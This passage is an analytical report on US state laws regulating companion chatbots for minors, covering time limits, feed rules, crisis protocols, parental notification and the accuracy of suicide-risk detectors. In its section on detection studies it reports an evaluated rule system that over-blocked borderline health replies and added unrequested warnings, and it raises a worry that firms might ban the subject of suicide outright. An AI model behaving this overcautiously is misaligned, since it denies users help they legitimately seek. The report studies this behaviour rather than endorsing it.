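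The repeal addresses TechNet's complaint that operators would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules for minors. The enacted text gives no reason for ending the old rules six months before the new ones start, and the gap may have been an oversight. The lapse in the reminder requirement probably matters less than the lapse in the rule on sexual material, because reminders seem to change behaviour very little. Many companies will need a reminder system anyway, because Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on 1 January.

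After July, California will require "usage reminders" and a periodic AI disclosure during long interactions, without a fixed interval. A three-hour interval would make little sense with a one-hour session limit, though it could still have helped children whose parents lift the limit.

### Limits on social media feeds

The laws on feeds intervene at different points in the process that supplies the next post.

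| Law | Users | Feature targeted |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 976 (2024) | Under 18 | Personalised ranking; notifications at night and during school hours; time on the feed |
| California: AB 1709 (2026) | Under 16 | Features such as infinite scroll and autoplay |
| Virginia: SB 854 (2025) | Under 16 | Total time on each platform |
| New York: SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Under 18 | Personalised ranking; notifications at night |

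SB 976 requires a parent's consent before a platform can show a child an "addictive feed", meaning one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device. Without consent, a child can still see posts from accounts they follow, for example in order of publication, but the platform can't use the child's viewing history to decide what comes next. If a parent allows the personalised feed, SB 976 sets a default limit of one hour a day, which the parent can change. Until the end of 2026, the law protects only users whom the platform actually knows to be children. From 1 January 2027, it protects everyone whom the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult.

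New York's law also requires parental consent for personalised feeds, and for notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m. Its requirements take effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules. Unlike SB 976, it sets no default limit on hours of use.

AB 1709 requires platforms to either remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or keep those users off the service, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation urged a veto, arguing that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a social media ban for this age group. If platforms find it cheaper to exclude children than to redesign the product for them, AB 1709 could produce the outcome Newsom cited in vetoing AB 1064.

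Virginia's law limits use to one hour a day on each platform and does not restrict the feed. A parent can raise or lower the limit. The trade group NetChoice has challenged the law in court. Of the four laws, Virginia's is the closest to the time limits in Adam's Law, and it has the same weakness of counting time on each company's service separately. A child with accounts on four platforms could scroll for four hours a day without a parent raising any limit.

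Some of these restrictions apply to chatbots more easily than others. Notifications work in much the same way on chatbots and recommender systems. A chatbot's memory roughly corresponds to personalised ranking, since each uses past behaviour to make the next reply or item more appealing. A chatbot has no infinite scroll to remove, because the user has to write a message to get another reply.

### Evidence from game curfews and caps

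South Korea banned children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. in November 2011. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi et al., 2018) compared national survey data from before and after the ban. Internet use among the children it covered fell at first and then rose again. Choi and colleagues judged the effect too small to matter in practice.

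Children could get round the curfew by using a parent's identity number or by playing mobile games, which it largely did not cover. The curfew also led Microsoft to restrict the accounts needed for Minecraft, a popular children's game, to adults in South Korea, so children there were officially barred from playing it in 2021. The government abolished the curfew at the start of 2022 and relied instead on an existing system that let families choose the hours when children could play.

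China imposed stricter limits and tied game accounts to real identities. From November 2019, minors could play for 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government limited play to 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They analysed more than seven billion hours of play recorded by software built into many games. After the rule began, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything less than a twofold change as unimportant, so they did not conclude that the rule had increased heavy gaming. They found no sign that the rule had reduced heavy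 gaming, and a check covering the 2021 rule gave similar results.

The study's data did not identify which players were minors. If minors had made up a tenth of heavy players, even a perfectly enforced rule would have reduced heavy play by only a tenth, and a general rise among adults could have hidden that. The study is good evidence against a large fall in heavy gaming overall, but much weaker evidence about children, and it doesn't show whether they slept better or felt happier.

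Evasion is one likely reason for the disappointing result. In July 2021 the games company Tencent began using face scans to catch children playing at night on adults' accounts, which suggests that identity checks alone had not stopped them.

### What carries over to chatbots

California's limits will probably be easier to evade than China's, because they depend mainly on an age that someone entered when setting up a device. But California lets parents adjust the limits, so some families who would have helped a child evade a fixed curfew can change the setting instead.

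Switching services to get around a time limit may be a bigger problem for chatbots than for games. A player who leaves a game may lose teammates and progress, while a student can paste the same question into another general assistant within seconds. Companion apps are harder to replace because users become attached to a particular character. Turning off memory may weaken that attachment, but it also leaves the child with less to lose by switching. Three operators could together lawfully provide six hours a day, and a model running on the child's own computer may have no operator to enforce a limit.

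Time limits might help keep a chatbot's safety measures from degrading, a benefit they don't have for games. Adam's Law refers to the risk that these measures will degrade when a chatbot draws on earlier conversations, and it mentions limits on long exchanges as a possible control. Ending a session could help if the next one starts afresh. It would help much less if the child reopened the same conversation after five minutes, as the law allows 16- and 17-year-olds to do.

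The most serious difference between limiting games and limiting chatbots is that a chatbot that closes after an hour might cut off a child who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. The time limits contain no exception for this. A child might also use up the two hours on homework, then try to write to the chatbot in distress late that night. If the app has locked the text box, the child can't send a message, so the operator can't detect the distress.

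Operators can reduce this danger within the law. They could warn the child ten minutes before the limit and put a crisis referral on every lock screen, even when the system has detected no risk. A direct connection to a human counsellor would not count as time with a companion chatbot, so it could remain available after the limit. It is less clear whether the chatbot itself may continue the conversation. A narrow exception for crises would settle that, but it might teach children that mentioning self-harm unlocks more time.

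## What crisis protocols must contain

An operator's crisis protocol determines what happens if a user mentions suicide or self-harm during a chatbot conversation. The twelve state companion-chatbot laws usually bar operators from offering a chatbot in the state without one, according to Tobey and colleagues. Several laws also require the protocol to cover other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, eating disorders and violence towards others.

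A complete protocol would have six steps:

1. Detect that the user has expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm.
2. Restrain the chatbot's own output so that it doesn't encourage or assist the user.
3. Refer the user to a crisis service.
4. Escalate the response if the risk is severe or the user persists.
5. Notify someone else, such as a parent.
6. Record what happened and report on it.

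Each of the main laws requires some of these steps. Oregon's and Colorado's laws apply from 1 January 2027, and the crisis duties in Adam's Law apply from 1 July 2027.

| Step | New York | California: SB 243 | Oregon | Colorado | California: Adam's Law (children only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reasonable efforts | Implied by the duty to refer | Evidence-based methods | Yes | Implied by the duties to refer and escalate |
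| Restrain output | Not mentioned | Prevent suicide and self-harm content | Prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm | Report measures against responses that encourage or assist | Reduce any material risk of statements promoting suicide or self-harm |
| Refer | Crisis service | Crisis service | 988 hotline, or a youth line for under-25s | Crisis service | Crisis service, within the app |
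| Escalate | No rule | No rule | If the user persists after a referral | For repeated or severe signs of crisis | For a credible and imminent threat |
| Notify | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | A linked parent, or else direct access to 988 |
| Record and report | No rule | Publish protocol; yearly report to the state | Publish protocol; yearly public report | Yearly report to the attorney general | Publish a policy; keep some records for three years |

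### What the chatbot writes and what the user writes

California's SB 243 mainly regulates what the chatbot says. The enacted text bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" from reaching them. The protocol must include a crisis referral for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. A referral doesn't control what the chatbot writes next, so the operator also needs to restrict the chatbot's output, for example by training the model not to encourage self-harm or by running a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it.

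The statute requires operators to have a protocol, but it doesn't define the content they must prevent or guarantee that the protocol will prevent it. The law therefore falls short of how Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, described it. She said that under the new law companion chatbots could no longer discuss suicide with children or vulnerable people, according to CP24's *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* (2025).

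A total ban on the subject probably wouldn't help either. If a chatbot couldn't ask "Are you thinking about suicide?", a distressed user would get a phone number and then a change of subject. But SB 243's reporting section requires operators to report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation", which could lead cautious companies to block the subject entirely. Oregon's law avoids this problem by restricting only content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

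*Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), section 1701 of New York's General Business Law, requires a protocol "to take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" a user's suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. The section doesn't mention the chatbot's own output, although an operator could hardly claim to be addressing suicidal thoughts if its chatbot encouraged them.

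The two laws also treat undetected messages differently. New York requires a referral "upon detection", so an operator that made reasonable efforts and still missed a message doesn't have to provide one. California requires a referral "if the user expresses" suicidal ideation, whether or not the software detects it. A bereaved family could argue that the operator lacked the protocol SB 243 requires, because their child expressed suicidal thoughts and received no referral. The operator would reply, also with support from the text, that its duty is to maintain a protocol and that even a good one sometimes fails.

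### One message under three laws

Suppose a 16-year-old writes to a companion chatbot, "I don't think I want to be here any more." The app shows a hotline number, and the teenager replies, "I'm not calling anyone. I just don't want to wake up tomorrow."

In New York, the operator must have made reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation in the first message, which is difficult because "here" could mean a party or a town. If the system detects it, the chatbot must refer the teenager to 988, a crisis text line or another appropriate service. The second message is clearer and calls for another referral. The word "addressing" may require something more, because the statute describes detection and referral as only part of the protocol, but it doesn't specify what.

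SB 243 requires a crisis referral when a user's message expresses suicidal ideation, a term the statute leaves undefined. The operator's protocol must also aim to stop the chatbot from answering with suicide or self-harm content. Both duties apply to each such message, and the operator must include every referral notice in the total it reports annually.

Oregon's law is more specific about the referral, which must include contact information and a hyperlink for 988. If the operator has identified the user as under 25, the chatbot may instead offer a youth line staffed by peers. Oregon is the only one of the three states where the second message clearly changes what the operator must do. Because the teenager is still expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise.

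None of the three laws requires the chatbot to end the conversation when a user expresses suicidal ideation. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, a Future of Privacy Forum article, Hanson finds that none of the recently enacted state laws sets a threshold for doing so. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* obliges a chatbot to stop engaging when a user's prompt concerns sexual conduct with a minor, but for suicidal ideation it requires only a protocol.

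Treating the two subjects differently makes sense. Cutting off a suicidal user could leave them alone during a crisis, while continuing the chat exposes them to whatever the model writes next. A middle course would be for the chatbot to end the role-play, drop its persona and keep talking in plain language until the user reaches a person. All three laws seem to allow this, but none requires it.

### When the user persists

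An earlier version of Oregon's bill had a much simpler rule for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The chatbot would have repeated the referral until they stopped. This would have been easy for operators to program and for regulators to check. But a teenager who has just refused to call a hotline has little use for the same link a fifth time, and might learn to stop mentioning suicide to make the message go away.

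The enacted wording is better suited to the problem but harder to enforce. It leaves the operator to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot should do next. The chatbot might ask directly about immediate danger, help the user name a person they could call, or offer to open a text line instead of a phone call. The statute doesn't require a clinician to approve the design or a human to join the conversation.

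Oregon's law requires the chatbot to supply a link, and its text also assigns the further intervention to the chatbot. *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026), from Lines for Life, an organisation that runs crisis lines, presents the law as connecting teenagers to human care, which is a fair account of its purpose but overstates the duty.

Colorado and Georgia require escalation for users with repeated or severe crisis indicators, according to Tobey and colleagues. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules define such indicators as signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm risk that "recur throughout a user's interactions" or that reflect heightened risk on an evidence-based measure. The second message in the example might meet either definition, though two messages in a minute may not be a long enough pattern to count as "throughout."

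An operator has to keep some record of earlier conversations to notice a pattern over several weeks. The draft would turn off memory for minors by default but let operators retain data for the minimum period needed to safeguard a minor. An operator could therefore record that a child had shown signs of crisis on three evenings without using those conversations to make the chatbot more appealing.

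The draft rules call for operators to explain whether and when a human reviews a case, what threshold triggers the review, and when they contact emergency services or the police. The rules don't prescribe what escalation must involve. They were not yet final in late October, so these details may change.

China's December 2025 draft on human-like AI services would have required a more drastic response when a user explicitly threatened suicide: a person had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Regulators softened the draft's break reminder in the final measures, so the draft alone is a poor guide to what providers must do now.

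### Telling a parent

Adam's Law is the only one of the laws in the table that provides for telling a parent. The enacted text published by CalMatters applies when the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of two things:

- Notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the parent's account is linked to the child's and the notice does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child. The operator must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
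- Give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

The operator may choose between notifying a parent and giving the child a way to reach crisis services. If telling the parent would be dangerous, or no parent has linked an account, only the second option remains. Eichen and Leong also read the duty as a choice. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla described the bill as "requiring notice to a parent" when there is a threat, which is stronger than the text. A company could comply by putting a 988 button in every child's app and never notify a parent of a threat.

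The June draft was much stricter than the enacted law, which has a narrower trigger and no fixed deadline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, operators would have notified a linked parent by default within 12 hours whenever the child's account showed a "substantial risk" of any harm the bill covered, including self-harm, financial loss and invasions of privacy. The summary mentions no exception for a dangerous parent.

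Notifying a parent earlier helps because a hotline depends on the child making contact, and the teenager in the example has already refused. A parent can sit with the child, arrange care and watch for danger over the following days. A parent may also know things the operator can't see, such as a previous crisis or a recent bereavement. Some of this benefit is lost under the enacted law, which doesn't require notice until a threat is imminent. The teenager's first message probably wouldn't meet that standard, though the second might.

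Notifying a parent can also put a child at risk. If a teenager is suicidal because a parent hits them, a message to that parent might lead to more violence. A gay or transgender teenager might have told the chatbot something their parents would punish. The law's exception would cover likely violence and probably being thrown out of the house. It less clearly covers a parent's contempt, which can be dangerous for a suicidal child.

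The operator has to judge from a chat log, often quickly, whether it is safe to tell a parent. "My dad would kill me if he knew" may be a figure of speech or a warning. The law doesn't forbid the operator from having the chatbot ask the child whether telling a parent is safe. A child who wants to keep the conversation secret could answer no, but even if the operator wrongly concludes that a parent is dangerous, the child can still contact 988 directly.

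Even a notice that leaves out the conversation could lead a parent to it. Adam's Law doesn't require the operator to send a transcript, so the operator could tell the parent only that the child may be in danger. But the law also preserves parents' ability to request a child's personal information, to the extent California's privacy statute allows, and a notice gives them a strong reason to do so.

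Virginia gives its schools clearer instructions for a similar problem. Under the law amended by the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 2055* (2025), school staff must contact the parent of a student at imminent risk of suicide. If the student has indicated that parental abuse or neglect is a reason, staff must notify the local social services department instead. Adam's Law has no equivalent provision. A crisis counsellor can help a child through the immediate crisis but doesn't provide child-protection services, and an operator may not know which county the child lives in.

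Adam's Law also requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified if the chatbot detects a possible risk to their safety. Warning them is the honest approach, since a child who learned of the practice only after confiding in the chatbot would have good reason to feel betrayed. But the warning may also discourage some children from confiding, or lead them to another chatbot with no linked account. How often this happens will probably depend on the threshold for notifying parents, since children might accept a rule limited to emergencies more readily than one that reports every dark remark.

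On balance, the exception for dangerous homes is right, but the law gives operators too much freedom to choose between the two options. Unless something suggests that a parent is a threat, a child in imminent danger should be connected to 988 and also get help from a nearby adult. Operators can already do both, because the law requires "at least one".

The operator has a separate duty to notify a parent if it knows, based on a child's conversations with the chatbot, that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. It must do so if practicable, unless it has already notified a parent. This duty isn't limited to linked accounts. It also lacks the exception for notices that would endanger the child, which matters because many children survive self-harm and go home to the parents who were notified.

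The operator must then keep, for at least three years, any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. Notifying a parent about an imminent threat also triggers this requirement, but giving the child access to 988 apparently doesn't. This gives a company that fears lawsuits another reason to prefer the 988 button.

### "Evidence-based methods"

Section 22603(d) of California's SB 243 requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This contradicts Tobey and colleagues, who cite the same phrase in Hawaii's law and write that, apart from Oregon's law, only Hawaii's refers even indirectly to clinical practice. Colorado's statute also uses the phrase, judging by the draft rules that define it, and Hanson reports that Connecticut requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding to users.

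Oregon requires evidence-based methods for detecting the user messages that trigger a referral. California's clause on evidence-based methods is in the section on annual reports, yet the required report doesn't include any measurement of suicidal ideation. The clause could govern how operators detect the cases behind the referral count, or it could require them to measure ideation among their users but let them keep the results to themselves.

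Colorado's draft is the most precise. It defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. A reliable method gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it claims to measure. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the method identifies, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it correctly clears. The draft's examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth item of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire.

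Those examples are clinical screening tools, which ask people direct questions. Their validation doesn't carry over to a classifier that scans messages for signs of risk, even if its developers borrowed the wording. An operator could have its chatbot ask the screening questions once a message raised concern, or have trained reviewers apply the scale to transcripts. Either way, the operator would first have to detect the message. Hanson knows of no scalable and highly accurate method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings.

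The standard may be impossible for any operator to meet if regulators interpret it strictly, but a loose interpretation would let any detector supported by a research paper pass. A workable rule would require operators to test their own systems on realistic conversations, publish the error rates and repeat the test after each major update. Colorado's draft comes close, because operators would report their measures of effectiveness and how these have changed over time.

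Better detection also requires operators to handle more sensitive data. Hanson points out that software that infers a user's mental state creates health information, and that privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict processing such inferences. Oregon's law covers "intent" as well as ideation, which requires more inference. An operator can limit the conflict between detection and privacy by using these inferences only for safety and deleting them promptly, but it can't detect suicidal thoughts without analysing what people write.

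### Publishing the protocol

California and Oregon require operators to publish details of their protocols online. Neither statute defines "details", so a company might post a short statement that it uses automated systems to detect signs of self-harm and directs users to 988.

Colorado's draft gives twelve examples of what an operator's description to the attorney general could include, which make a useful checklist for judging any company's published protocol. The short statement above would cover at most two of them: what resources users see and how the operator detects risk. It would leave out the risk levels the operator distinguishes, how the operator treats ambiguous remarks, how it tells figurative language from real danger, and when it detects a risk but shows no resources. The statement also wouldn't explain what happens when a user refuses help, which Oregon's law requires the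 protocol to cover.

Companies can fairly withhold the exact words or scores that trigger a response, because some users would learn to avoid them if they were published. That reason doesn't justify hiding whether a human ever reads a conversation or whether the company calls the police, which users need to know before they confide in a chatbot. From July 2027, Adam's Law will also require operators that admit children to publish a description of their crisis protocols, but only a "high-level" one.

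### Why the number of referrals says little about safety

From 1 July 2027, California operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The first reports will cover 2026. The office posts the data online, whereas Oregon operators must post a similar report themselves by 31 December each year. Read literally, Oregon's law would require the first report, due at the end of 2027, to cover 2026, when the state's duty to refer did not yet exist.

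A referral count records how often the software displayed a message referring someone to a crisis service. It can rise because more people are suicidal, the app has gained users, or the detector has improved or started flagging song lyrics, and it can fall because users are safer or the detector has broken. It also doesn't show whether anyone contacted the crisis service or what the chatbot wrote afterwards.

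Repeated referrals to one person also inflate the total. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and counting each one would have added more than 100 referrals to its annual figure.

Colorado's draft rules are meant to make the count more informative. The statute lets the Attorney General's office require any additional metrics "necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of operators' safeguards, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Under the August draft, operators would also have to report their total number of conversations and referral accuracy, meaning the share of referrals made in response to a real expression of risk.

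These additions help, but they don't reveal how many cases the system missed. Imagine two operators that each handle a million conversations in a year and send 1,000 referrals, no more than one per conversation:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that involve suicidal thoughts | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Referrals sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct referrals | 900 | 800 |
| Referral accuracy (correct referrals ÷ all referrals) | 90% | 80% |
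| Cases missed | 1,100 | 200 |
| Share of cases found (correct referrals ÷ all cases) | 45% | 80% |

The two operators would look identical in California's report. Colorado's referral accuracy would make A look better, even though A misses more than half of its users' expressions of suicidal thoughts. A regulator needs the last row to see the difference.

Colorado's draft partly addresses this by asking operators how they identify and measure failures to detect risk. An operator could estimate the number of missed cases by having trained reviewers read a random sample of conversations that the system had not flagged. In a sample of 10,000, they would expect to find about 11 missed cases at operator A and two at operator B. This statistic is more useful, but collecting it would reduce users' privacy because reviewers would have to read thousands of private conversations to find those few cases.

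The draft would let operators reuse a report written for another state, with an appendix for anything missing. It would also let the department demand the underlying records, which operators would have to produce within 30 days. One date in the August text needs correcting, because the first report is due by 1 July 2027 but is supposed to cover all of 2027.

California's reports can't include these extra figures, because SB 243 limits them to "only the information listed" in the statute. An operator that wanted to give the state its total number of conversations would have to publish it elsewhere.

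## How well crisis detection and referral work

A crisis protocol helps someone only if the software detects the danger, the chatbot responds well and the person gets support. In recent tests, general assistants almost always responded to explicit statements of suicidal thoughts with a referral. They did much worse when signs of distress built up gradually or when the user refused the referral. Companion apps did worse than most general assistants. Crisis lines probably help many of the people who contact them, but most people who see a hotline number don't seem to call it.

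### How software detects risk

The simplest detectors search messages for listed words and phrases. An operator can see exactly why a rule flagged a message, but the rule will miss indirect statements and flag song lyrics, jokes and news stories. Keyword rules work better for narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains the number 988.

A classifier is a separate model that gives each message a score for signs of self-harm. The operator chooses the threshold score that triggers a response. A lower threshold catches more people at risk but produces more false alarms. Many operators use a ready-made classifier, known as a moderation API, from a large AI company.

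The chatbot's own language model can also detect risk if its developer has trained it to respond to suicidal statements. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes both methods in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to direct suicidal users to professional help, and separate classifiers block replies that break its safety rules. The company acknowledged that the classifiers had failed to block some content, usually because they underestimated its severity.

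Clinical scales such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale grade severity, distinguishing a passive wish to be dead from active thoughts of suicide, an intention to act and a specific plan. A developer can put the scale's definitions into a prompt and have a language model assign a level to a message. Some legal duties depend on severity, such as the one in Adam's Law that applies only to a credible and imminent threat.

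*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested whether moderation flags can measure the severity of suicide risk. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a suicide forum on Reddit into four levels based on the Columbia scale. The researchers then tested how well OpenAI's moderation scores matched those labels, compared with language models given the psychiatrist's definitions. They used macro F1, which reflects both missed cases and false labels and gives each level equal weight. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.238. The best moderation method scored 0.395, and the best language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.562.

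The moderation scores separated the two lower severity levels from the two higher ones well, slightly better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. But they placed too many posts in the most severe level. The best moderation method put 21 of the 54 posts expressing passive suicidal thoughts in the level meant for attempts and imminent danger. An operator that relied on these scores to decide when to call a parent would treat many such users as emergencies.

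The comparison is biased towards the clinical prompt, because the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the prompt and the reference ratings. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right level for only 59% of the posts. Every post came from a forum about suicide, so the study can't show how often either method would flag ordinary conversation.

Another approach turns clinicians' judgements into fixed rules. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists agreed on four checks for a chatbot's replies, one of which requires a crisis resource when the user shows signs of crisis. A language model answered 15 factual questions about each exchange, a text search answered one more, and the rules turned the answers into a verdict. The study compared this system with the same model judging each exchange directly.

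The rules raised false crisis alarms on 39 of 81 exchanges (48.1%), compared with 23 (28.4%) for direct judgement. Each method missed two of the 13 replies that needed a crisis resource but lacked one. Most of the excess caution came from assuming the more dangerous possibility whenever a fact was unclear. A revised version of the system blocked 16% of replies to 500 borderline health prompts, up from 6%. It also added a line recommending professional help to 72.8% of the replies and left 11.2% unchanged. Lyu and colleagues conclude that it isn't ready for use.

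Fixed rules make mistakes easier to trace. When the language model judged exchanges directly, it classified 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as still needing one. When asked only whether those 55 replies contained a resource, it correctly answered yes for 54. An operator could improve reliability by using a language model to answer small factual questions and ordinary code to make the final decision, provided the code doesn't treat every uncertain case as an emergency.

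### Why long and fictional conversations defeat detection

A classifier that scores one message at a time will miss a series of worrying remarks if each falls below its threshold. A language model that receives the whole transcript can in principle assess the remarks together, but it may respond mainly to the latest request.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether spreading signs of risk through a conversation changes how models respond. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either together in the final message or spread throughout. Three community mental health workers decided what a good response would be in each of nine scenarios, and the researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models.

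When the signs of distress all appeared in one message, four of the models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded well enough in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the signs appeared gradually, those models did so in only 3% to 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 68–97% to 59–87%. The models received the same information either way, so a test that puts all the signs in one message can greatly overstate how well a system detects distress in normal use. Many of these conversations would probably not trigger California's or New York's law, because those laws require a response to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not to distress in general.

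Long conversations can also weaken a chatbot's response after it has detected the risk. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but violate its safeguards after many messages. By October the company estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, its latest changes improved the rate of safe responses by 50%. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so it is hard to know how many failures remain. The notes are a working example of the limited safety memory that Colorado's draft rules would allow for minors.

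Role-play is also difficult for crisis detectors because a character's words can be identical to a real disclosure, so the detector has to infer whose feelings they express. It will miss users who speak through a character if it treats all fiction as harmless, but it will interrupt every tragic story if it treats all fiction as real. A companion chatbot's instructions to stay in character also conflict with the need to stop and ask a plain question. A detector that runs outside the role-play and can suspend it avoids that conflict, but it still has to judge what the user means.

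### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Let *p* be the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Let *s* be the detector's sensitivity, the share of those users whom it flags, and *c* its specificity, the share of other users whom it correctly leaves alone. Then:

share of alerts that are correct = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

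The top of the fraction counts true alerts, and the bottom adds the false ones.

OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Krishnan and colleagues put this at more than 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI called the 0.15% figure an initial estimate and warned that small differences in measurement could change it considerably.

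Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among a million users, 1,500 show signs of a crisis. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its alerts are correct.

| Specificity | True alerts per million users | False alerts per million users | Share of alerts that are correct |
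|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11.9% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

These accuracy figures are assumptions. No operator seems to have published its detector's specificity on ordinary conversations, although that number largely determines whether its alerts are useful. The false-alarm rates from Lyu and colleagues can't be used instead, because their sample contained far more distress than normal traffic does.

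The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the unit being screened. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector screened each message with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 4% of its alerts would be correct. A user who sends 50 harmless messages a week would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alert that week if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since someone who writes dark poetry will set off the detector repeatedly and someone who asks for recipes rarely will.

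A person who triggers a false alert may still be grieving, self-harming or having passive thoughts of suicide without a plan, and may welcome support. Experts also disagree about how to judge such cases. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians who read the same simulated conversation chose the same level of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether responses on sensitive subjects were acceptable. When developers test a detector against clinicians' judgments, it can't be much more accurate than those judgments.

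### Different thresholds for a hotline message and a call to a parent

An operator should act on an alert when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. If *q* is the share of alerts that are correct, this means:

q × benefit of a correct response > (1 − q) × harm of a mistaken one

When 12% of alerts are correct, there are about 7.4 false alerts for each true one, so responding is worthwhile only if a correct response does at least 7.4 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. A hotline message can plausibly meet that test, because most people who see one by mistake lose a few seconds, while a person in danger may get help. A low alert threshold therefore makes sense for a short message that lets the conversation continue.

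Calling a parent on the same alert is much harder to justify. The operator would make more than seven mistaken calls for every correct one, and some would reveal private thoughts or put a child at risk of violence. Parents who receive mistaken calls might also learn to ignore later ones.

The example detector's alerts may be correct somewhat more often for teenagers, because suicidal thoughts are more common among them. A report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, cites an estimate that 2.6 million Americans aged 12 to 17, roughly one in ten, seriously considered suicide in a year. If 0.5% of teenage users showed signs of planning each week, only about 31% of the detector's alerts would be correct.

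A narrower legal trigger increases the share of flags that are false alarms, because fewer users meet it. If one in ten users with signs of planning were in imminent danger, about 1.3% of the flags from an equally accurate detector for imminent danger would be correct. Adam's Law rightly reserves notices to parents for serious threats, but operators need much better evidence than a single classifier score before they send one.

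Operators can increase the share of alerts that are correct by adding a second check. Suppose an operator puts all 11,335 alerts from the first example through a check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, 1,215 true alerts and about 500 false ones remain, so 71% are correct. But the two stages together miss 285 of the 1,500 people, compared with 150 for the first detector alone. The operator can reduce the effect of these extra misses by showing the hotline message after the first alert and using the second check only to decide whether to call a parent.

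A second program that reads the same message will probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes. Asking the user directly about suicide and immediate danger provides new information, and so does having a trained person read the conversation. Human review of every alert would be difficult at ChatGPT's size. Assuming 800 million weekly users, of whom 1.2 million show signs of planning suicide, the example detector would produce about nine million alerts a week.

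### What general assistants do after an explicit disclosure

Chatbots have become considerably better at detecting crises. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a June 2026 review, cites an earlier test in which none of 29 commercial chatbots gave an adequate crisis response. Madad (2025) found in *InvisibleBench* that four models from that period detected between 11.8% and 44.8% of crises in simulated conversations with family caregivers.

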